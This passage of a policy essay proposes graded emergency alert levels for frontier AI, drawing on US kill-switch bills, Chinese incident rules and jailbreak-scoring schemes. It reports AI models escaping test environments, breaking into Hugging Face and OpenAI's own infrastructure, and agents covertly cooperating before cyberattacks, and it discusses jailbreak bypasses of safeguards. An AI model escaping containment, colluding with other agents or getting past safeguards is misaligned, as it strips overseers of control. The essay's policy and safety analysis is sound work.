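The trigger is less suited to early evidence. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the homeland security secretary could act only after one of the listed kinds of incident. Amazon's report would probably not have qualified, because it described people getting around a safeguard, and no model had escaped control or hurt anyone. The Hugging Face intrusion probably would have qualified as a loss of control, even without deaths or heavy damage. An order could therefore follow a near miss, but not a worrying test result. Lieu's office describes the power more broadly, saying an order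 could cover any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Congress would need to settle which version is meant, because the broader one would allow an order before any incident.

The bill's scope might also be too narrow. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and that shutdown orders apply to deployed models. If the final rules follow that description closely, a developer could argue that an order doesn't cover a model still in testing. One of the two models in the Hugging Face intrusion was unreleased.

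Companies that lacked the required controls would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and those that defied an order would face up to $20 million a day. For a company earning $500 million a year from its model, $20 million is nearly fifteen times a day's revenue. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its model would make more each day by keeping it running than it would pay in penalties. A penalty set as a share of revenue would deter large and small developers more evenly.

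The SAFE AI Act would do more before an emergency. Developers would have to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, and outsiders would check their work, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power to stop a model is in addition to these duties. "Serious and immediate danger" could cover capability evidence if officials read "danger" as including harm that hasn't happened yet, but it would be hard to show from a test score that the danger is immediate.

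The Senate draft is the only one of the three whose main power applies before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on aides and others close to the talks. The negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power the government would hold, and there was a dispute over who would run the safety tests. That dispute matters because the tester would decide whether a model was unsafe. A power to block releases would have done nothing about an unreleased model that got out during a test.

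The Senate draft would override state AI laws, while the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want to let states go further. Depending on its wording, the Senate draft could remove some of the duties California and New York have imposed on developers, in return for a federal power that officials might rarely use.

Only the Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, had a bill number in these months. Lieu said in August that Congress had to pass it before the end of the year (CNBC, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

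### Would graded orders satisfy either side?

Kevin Frazier's objection, that fear of AI catastrophe could make emergency powers routine before any emergency, looks stronger after June. The government brought about a worldwide shutdown with one letter, under a law most people associate with microchips. Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026) reproduces two law professors' argument that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" for the executive. The Anthropic case suggests that limiting the emergency statutes alone would not be enough, since Lutnick didn't use them.

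Safety groups worry instead that a dangerous model could keep running. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. Rep. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. The Hugging Face intrusion supports their concerns, because it happened at a leading developer during a test meant to measure this kind of ability.

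These positions are closer than they sound, because Anthropic, which received the letter, also wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, under a process set by statute and based on technical facts. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for such a power, together with protection against political favouritism. The disagreement with people who oppose any licensing is harder to resolve. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals ignore export rules, so restrictions mostly hold back American companies. His argument is strongest where other models have the same abilities, as Anthropic says they did in this case.

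Letting officials throttle or suspend a model as well as shut it down doesn't by itself answer Frazier's objection. If a single trigger authorises all three, the secretary can choose shutdown on the first day, much as a president can choose among emergency statutes. Milder orders are also easier to give. An official who would hesitate to shut down a popular model might throttle it on a rumour, and then do so again a month later. A separate standard of evidence for each step, an end date and review by a judge would restrain that official.

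A draft scale for the evidence already exists. After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic proposed four criteria: how much more the technique lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

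How officials combine the scores would matter as much as the criteria. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique gave users nothing new and was narrow, but it was fairly simple. Suppose it scored 0 and 1 out of 3 on the first two criteria and 3 on each of the other two. Adding the scores gives 7 out of 12, which looks like a moderate danger. Multiplying them gives zero, which is more sensible because a simple way to do something that any public model can already do adds almost no risk.

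With such a scale, a law could attach a different order to each range of scores. For a low score, the order might require the developer to give CAISI the details within a day and let it repeat the test. For a higher score, it could limit the affected abilities to listed customers for a week, renewable only with published reasons. Suspension would require a broad bypass that unlocked abilities no other public model offered. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the June evidence would have justified the first step, and CAISI's tests would have shown within days whether to go further.

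This would give safety groups an obligation that applies before any harm occurs, and Frazier a limit on what each kind of evidence permits. The first step would probably soon become routine, as Frazier could object, but a duty to share a test result is closer to ordinary regulation than to an emergency power.

The companies drafting the scale would also be hurt by a high score. Nuclear operators have the same conflict of interest, because their trade association writes the rules for declaring emergencies. CAISI could do the scoring instead, but it belongs to the department that issued the June order, so it would need to publish its scores before the commerce secretary decided how to respond.

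## Graded scales written for AI, and one tried on real events

China already ranks emergencies by colour, and its planners have been adding AI to that system since 2025. Under the Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, governments issue blue, yellow, orange or red warnings, with red the most serious. They choose the colour based on how urgent the event is, how it is developing and how much harm it might do. At blue and yellow, they activate emergency plans, collect reports and inform the public. At orange and red, they also put rescue teams on standby and can evacuate people or close public places. They must change the colour as the danger changes and lift the measures once it has passed, which the American emergency law does not require.

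The colours cover natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies that officials can foresee. The law's remaining category, which includes terrorist attacks, has no colours. An accident caused by an AI system might therefore get a warning while an AI-assisted attack might not. A separate 2017 national plan for cybersecurity incidents uses the same four colours and lets officials issue warnings for incidents that may happen.

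Zhang and colleagues report that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". The listing doesn't specify what would count as a yellow or orange AI warning.

### Incident levels and red lines in China

China's most detailed incident levels for AI come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It adopted emergency guidelines for generative AI services on 15 September 2025, nine months after publishing a draft. They set four incident levels: general, moderate, severe and particularly severe. The level depends on the effect on operations and data, business losses and social harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service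 security*. When a provider detects an incident, its response team assesses it, activates the relevant plan and immediately tries to limit the damage. Zhang and colleagues add that providers should monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time and review their own response afterwards.

All three criteria describe damage. Suppose a Chinese developer finds in testing that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. No service has failed, nobody has lost money and no member of the public has been harmed, so the finding would get the lowest level or none.

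The same finding would rank high in a framework that the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. The framework uses yellow lines as early-warning indicators and red lines to mark unacceptable risk. As a model approaches a yellow line, its developer should add protection and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on development or release. One red line for biology is making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework recommends testing for it with question sets such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. Anthropic's experience suggests that models will pass such quick tests before anyone can tell whether they would help a real novice.

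The Shanghai framework is a template that developers can adopt, and no regulator enforces it. Official documents have moved partly in the same direction. TC260's non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework* grades risks partly by a system's "level of intelligence", along with where and how widely people use it. The preface to version 3.0 (2026) warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might go beyond what people can predict or control. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute tested fifteen Chinese models that write code and rated two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often non-professionals could get complete attack code from a model. Chinese institutions can therefore grade capability, but have not connected the grades to the emergency colours.

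### Hazard levels proposed in the United States

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American policy paper from November 2026, proposes that the government set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the levels together within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents.

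The proposal borrows from biosafety levels and from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities. The nuclear categories depend mainly on how much radioactive material a site holds and how far the effects of a release could reach. A site can be in the top category without having had an accident. Applied to AI, this approach would grade capability evidence directly, unlike TC260's levels.

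Federal examiners would work inside the companies with the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities, and check whether the safeguards match the level. This would remove some of the conflict of interest in company tiers. But hazard levels classify a model and don't by themselves make anyone respond to news about it. A biosafety laboratory stays at its level for years. If someone finds a way around a model's safeguards, its hazard level might not change, because the model is no more capable than before, even though the danger has grown. The proposal also doesn't say who would decide in such a case or how fast.

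The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating for jailbreaks of AI safeguards in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rank software flaws. The rating's criteria are close to those Anthropic suggested for jailbreaks after the June suspension. A government could use the hazard level to judge how much a model could do in the wrong hands, and the jailbreak rating to judge how well its safeguards are working.

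### Escalating before anyone confirms harm

Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose eight criteria that officials would apply in order:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. The incident is within scope, which excludes military use, for example.
3. It involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control. If so, officials escalate immediately.
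4. It belongs to a pattern of related events that they should assess together.
5. The harm is serious enough on a five-level scale.
6. Containing it requires cooperation across borders.
7. It causes irreversible harm with consequences beyond one country.
8. It is a near miss that exposes a weakness other developers or countries may share.

Criteria 3 and 8 apply without confirmed harm. Gomez and Machado justify the immediate trigger by arguing that no single organisation can see the whole path to disaster. A developer may discover that someone has copied its weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. If the rules make it wait for proof of harm, it will report too late for anyone to intervene.

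They compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 and found two more ways to miss an incident. Rules written for single events may not cover manipulation or psychological harm that shows up only across thousands of conversations. Rules that depend on legal terms can also be unusable when officials must act quickly. An official can't easily decide within hours whether an incident infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". They suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand.

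Even good triggers are of little use if the people who apply them don't get the facts. Gomez and Machado found that only intelligence agencies and journalists detected some state-run influence campaigns, which left no signal in any developer's systems. Wasil and colleagues recommend that the American government regularly interview employees at the leading developers, set up a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and place auditors inside the companies. Employees could raise worries in interviews that they wouldn't put in a formal report.

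RAND's 2025 report on loss of control covers detection, escalation and containment for that danger alone. It recommends that governments and companies agree on definitions and warning signs in advance. Without agreement, officials could spend the first days of an incident debating whether it counts as one.

A common scale could also help governments talk to each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a notification arrangement between the United States and China. As a nuclear precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other at once about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects on their missile warning screens if these could create a risk of war. Both promises apply before any harm occurs. An AI agreement would need an equally concrete list of events, perhaps close to Gomez and Machado's immediate triggers.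 Unless the thief worked for one of the two governments, stolen model weights would be the easiest item to agree on, since neither government gains from a criminal group having them.

### Planning for what the government must be able to do

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, are sceptical of thresholds. Officials can disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it, and the disagreement can block any action. Mengesha and colleagues would rather ask what a government must be able to do across many possible crises. In their paper, a "capability" is something a government can do, such as making cloud companies cut off a rogue model.

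They wrote scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Within each class they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended, to get eight combinations. For each scenario, they then judged whether each government capability applied, whether officials could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects.

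The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so the numbers are illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule, because they help in many scenarios and rarely backfire. But when the researchers counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a model's deployment in 32%. Low alert levels suit the broadly useful measures, but a scale with only low levels would seldom stop a crisis outright.

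The other result is less favourable to grading. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. In those scenarios, a government that had prepared 10 would be little better off than one that had prepared none. Biological scenarios needed fewer capabilities, and existing agencies could already do part of the work.

### What governments had in December 2026

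No government appears to have published an alert scale based on what AI models can do. The EU's AI Act has a legal category for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but a model is either in it or not. Developers define any tiers within the category. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop among the gaps in Britain's rules.

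Officials finalised the White House's framework in August 2026 but have not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It may contain graded levels, but a hospital, a state government or a smaller developer cannot use them to prepare while they are unpublished.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act prescribes less and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, currently a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

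The draft SAFE Act would almost immediately give the commerce secretary its most drastic measure, the power to halt a model by emergency order, while most of the milder measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### An illustrative scale

The following four-level scale is invented for illustration. It is set in the United States, and each level applies to one model or to one kind of test across several companies.

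| Level | Trigger | Who decides | Measures | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check | A developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a published capability threshold, or someone shows CAISI a way around its safeguards | Nobody: the report raises the level | The developer shares the details within a day; CAISI repeats the test, including on rival models | 14 days, if CAISI has finished the test |
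| 2. Hold | CAISI confirms the finding, or a model escapes a test environment without reaching outside systems | CAISI's director | No new customers for the affected ability; no new copies of the weights; a warning to other developers | 30 days |
| 3. Restrict | A safeguard has failed on an ability that no other public model offers, or a model enters outside systems without permission | The commerce secretary, after CAISI publishes its finding | Only listed users keep the affected ability, or the company stops that kind of test; notice to other governments | 7 days |
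| 4. Stop | Serious harm has begun or is likely within days, and level 3 would not prevent it | The president | The developer shuts the model down everywhere, including internally; cloud companies search for copies | 3 days, then a judge must approve |

Officials could renew levels 2 and 3 only by publishing new evidence or explaining publicly why the old evidence still holds. CAISI would publish a list of the levels in force every month, even when it was empty, so that no one could mistake the lack of a list for a sign of safety. The list would leave out level 1, because a company could otherwise damage a competitor just by reporting it. News of a level 1 alert would still leak sometimes, so CAISI would need an explanation ready.

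Congress would have to pass a law for most of this. It would also need to make developers build controls that can restrict one ability or one group of users. Without those controls, an order at level 3 would become a shutdown, as the June order did.

### The events of 2026 on this scale

| Event | Actual response | Level on the illustrative scale |
|---|---|---|
| June: Amazon finds a way around Fable 5's safeguards | The government forces Anthropic to withdraw two models for eighteen days | 1, then 3 if the bypass unlocks abilities unavailable elsewhere |
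| July: OpenAI's models break out of a test and into Hugging Face | OpenAI strengthens its own protections | 3 for such tests at OpenAI, 2 for similar tests elsewhere |
| September: an Anthropic researcher resigns with a warning, and company leaders call for a slowdown | OpenAI pauses training | None without a specific finding |

The scale would have changed the response most in June. Amazon's report would have triggered level 1 on the Thursday, and Anthropic would have had the details by Friday. By Anthropic's account, it actually got 90 minutes' notice that Friday and no details. CAISI would have spent the weekend testing Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and on weaker models. If the weaker models did equally well, as Anthropic says they did, the alert would have expired. If the technique gave access to greater abilities, the commerce secretary could have limited the hacking-related ones to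 listed organisations, much as he did for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

A middle step also raises the chance of danger needed to justify a full halt. In the earlier invented figures for June, a day of open access causes an expected loss of 200 if the bypass is dangerous, and a halt causes a loss of 6 a day, so a halt is better than doing nothing when the chance of danger is above 3%. Suppose a restriction causes a loss of 1 a day and prevents 160 of the 200. At a 5% chance of danger, the halt has an expected net benefit of 4 a day, and the restriction has one of 7. The halt is better than the restriction only above 12.5%, where the expected benefit of preventing the other 40 exceeds the halt's extra loss of 5.

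Officials could still have disagreed about the June level, because level 3 depends on how the models compare with their rivals, and the administration and Anthropic made that comparison in different ways. CAISI would have to choose the rival models and the tasks before the next report arrives, or each side would pick those that favour it.

The July intrusion meets the trigger for level 3 without anyone having to estimate the damage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards so that the company could test their full hacking ability. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that the incident deserved level 2 because the fault lay in one badly isolated test. Officials could have replied that the important finding was that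 a model could beat the isolation.

The pattern criterion would have helped here. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet and hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments. With such failures at two developers, an official would have good reason to pause similar tests at all developers until someone had checked the isolation.

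The scale would probably not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI's agents had been communicating and working together beforehand, but Hiscott and colleagues describe this as information that came to light later, so it could not have triggered an alert in time. Level 1 might have been more useful afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework because its Astra model had come near a critical threshold for hacking, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Under the scale, OpenAI would have had to share the Astra test result with CAISI if it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

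The events of September are the hardest case. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic, said that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that AI-related shares fell worldwide the following Monday, after leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development. These people know more than the public does, so their alarm is evidence of danger, but it does not identify a model or a failed safeguard. An official who raised the alert level on that basis would not know what to restrict.

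Some officials would want a general alert in such a month anyway. The interviews that Wasil and colleagues propose would be a better response. If Coxon or his former colleagues described a particular result, CAISI could open a check on it. If a test result led OpenAI to pause training, the company would have had to report that too, and outsiders would have had a better idea of what should end the pause.

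The fall in share prices also shows that investors would sell a listed company's shares if CAISI raised the level on its main product. The company would lobby the director beforehand. CAISI could announce changes after markets close, but its staff would face the same pressure as the scientists at Long Valley, with much more money at stake.

### A sudden leap and a stolen model

The time limits suit models that change little from one month to the next. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, one generation of AI systems makes a company's research two or three times as fast, and the next makes it ten times as fast. At that pace, the company could do 140 days' worth of research in the 14 days allowed for a level 1 check. By the time CAISI finished its test, the company could already have built a more capable successor.

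Shorter deadlines would help only up to a point, because experts need time to judge a result. The SAFE draft's limits on growth address the problem more directly. If a developer had to stop at an agreed point until testers caught up, there would be time to use the levels. Without such a limit, a government facing a leap like this would go straight to level 4, and the lower levels would have served only as practice for it.

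The scale fails for a different reason when a model's weights are stolen, because the measures at levels 2 and 3 bind only the company that lost them. Shutting down the original at level 4 could make matters worse, because companies might lose a tool they were using to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks while the thief's copy kept running. Officials would need a separate plan for stolen models, with warnings to likely targets, searches by cloud companies and notice to other governments.

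Mengesha and colleagues suggest working from a scenario, such as an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers, and asking who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let that agency demand help from the cloud company. Officials can answer those questions today without estimating how likely the event is. If no agency has the legal power, Congress can grant it before anyone needs to set an alert level.

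### Low levels as an excuse

A cautious minister might declare level 1, announce that the government is responding and do nothing else. Tour boats kept running to Whakaari while the volcano was at alert level 2, and an intermediate alert in January 2020 might have delayed WHO's emergency declaration.

The scale has two defences against this. Each level includes a measure that would not otherwise happen, so raising the level cannot be purely symbolic. Level 1 also expires only if CAISI has finished its test. If the developer delays access, the level should rise to 2 on the fifteenth day, which gives the developer a reason not to delay. A delay at CAISI should lead to a public explanation instead of a higher level, because otherwise a shortage of testers would lead to restrictions on companies that had cooperated.

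Neither defence works against an official determined not to recognise level 3. CAISI's director could keep asking for one more test, or read "no other public model offers" so loosely that nothing qualifies. Publishing the test results would let others object. But a minister with only a binary declaration can also wait, and doesn't have to publish anything. The objection is most serious where a halt would have been right from the start and the low level gave officials a reason to postpone it. Level 1 should therefore never be a required stage on the way to level 4.

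### Levels that only rise

Models keep gaining abilities and rarely lose them, so an alert level based on ability alone would reach the top within a few years and stay there, as the American colour-coded terrorism alert stayed at yellow. People would then stop paying attention to the level.

The illustrative scale avoids part of this by grading the gap between what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Repairing a safeguard closes the gap and lowers the level, even though the model is as capable as before. When a precaution proves permanently necessary, Congress or a regulator should move it into the ordinary rules. Anthropic did something similar with its classifiers for biological weapons, which began as a precaution for one model and became standard for later ones.

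A level can also fall because competitors catch up, which is more troubling. Level 3 depends on an ability that no other public model offers, so the trigger no longer applies once a few competitors offer it too. This makes sense for an order against one company, because restricting its model alone would avert little harm. But the country is in more danger when five companies sell the ability than when one does. CAISI would then need to raise the level for all five, which means restricting several large companies at once over the same evidence. Some of them may release their models' weights to the public before it can.
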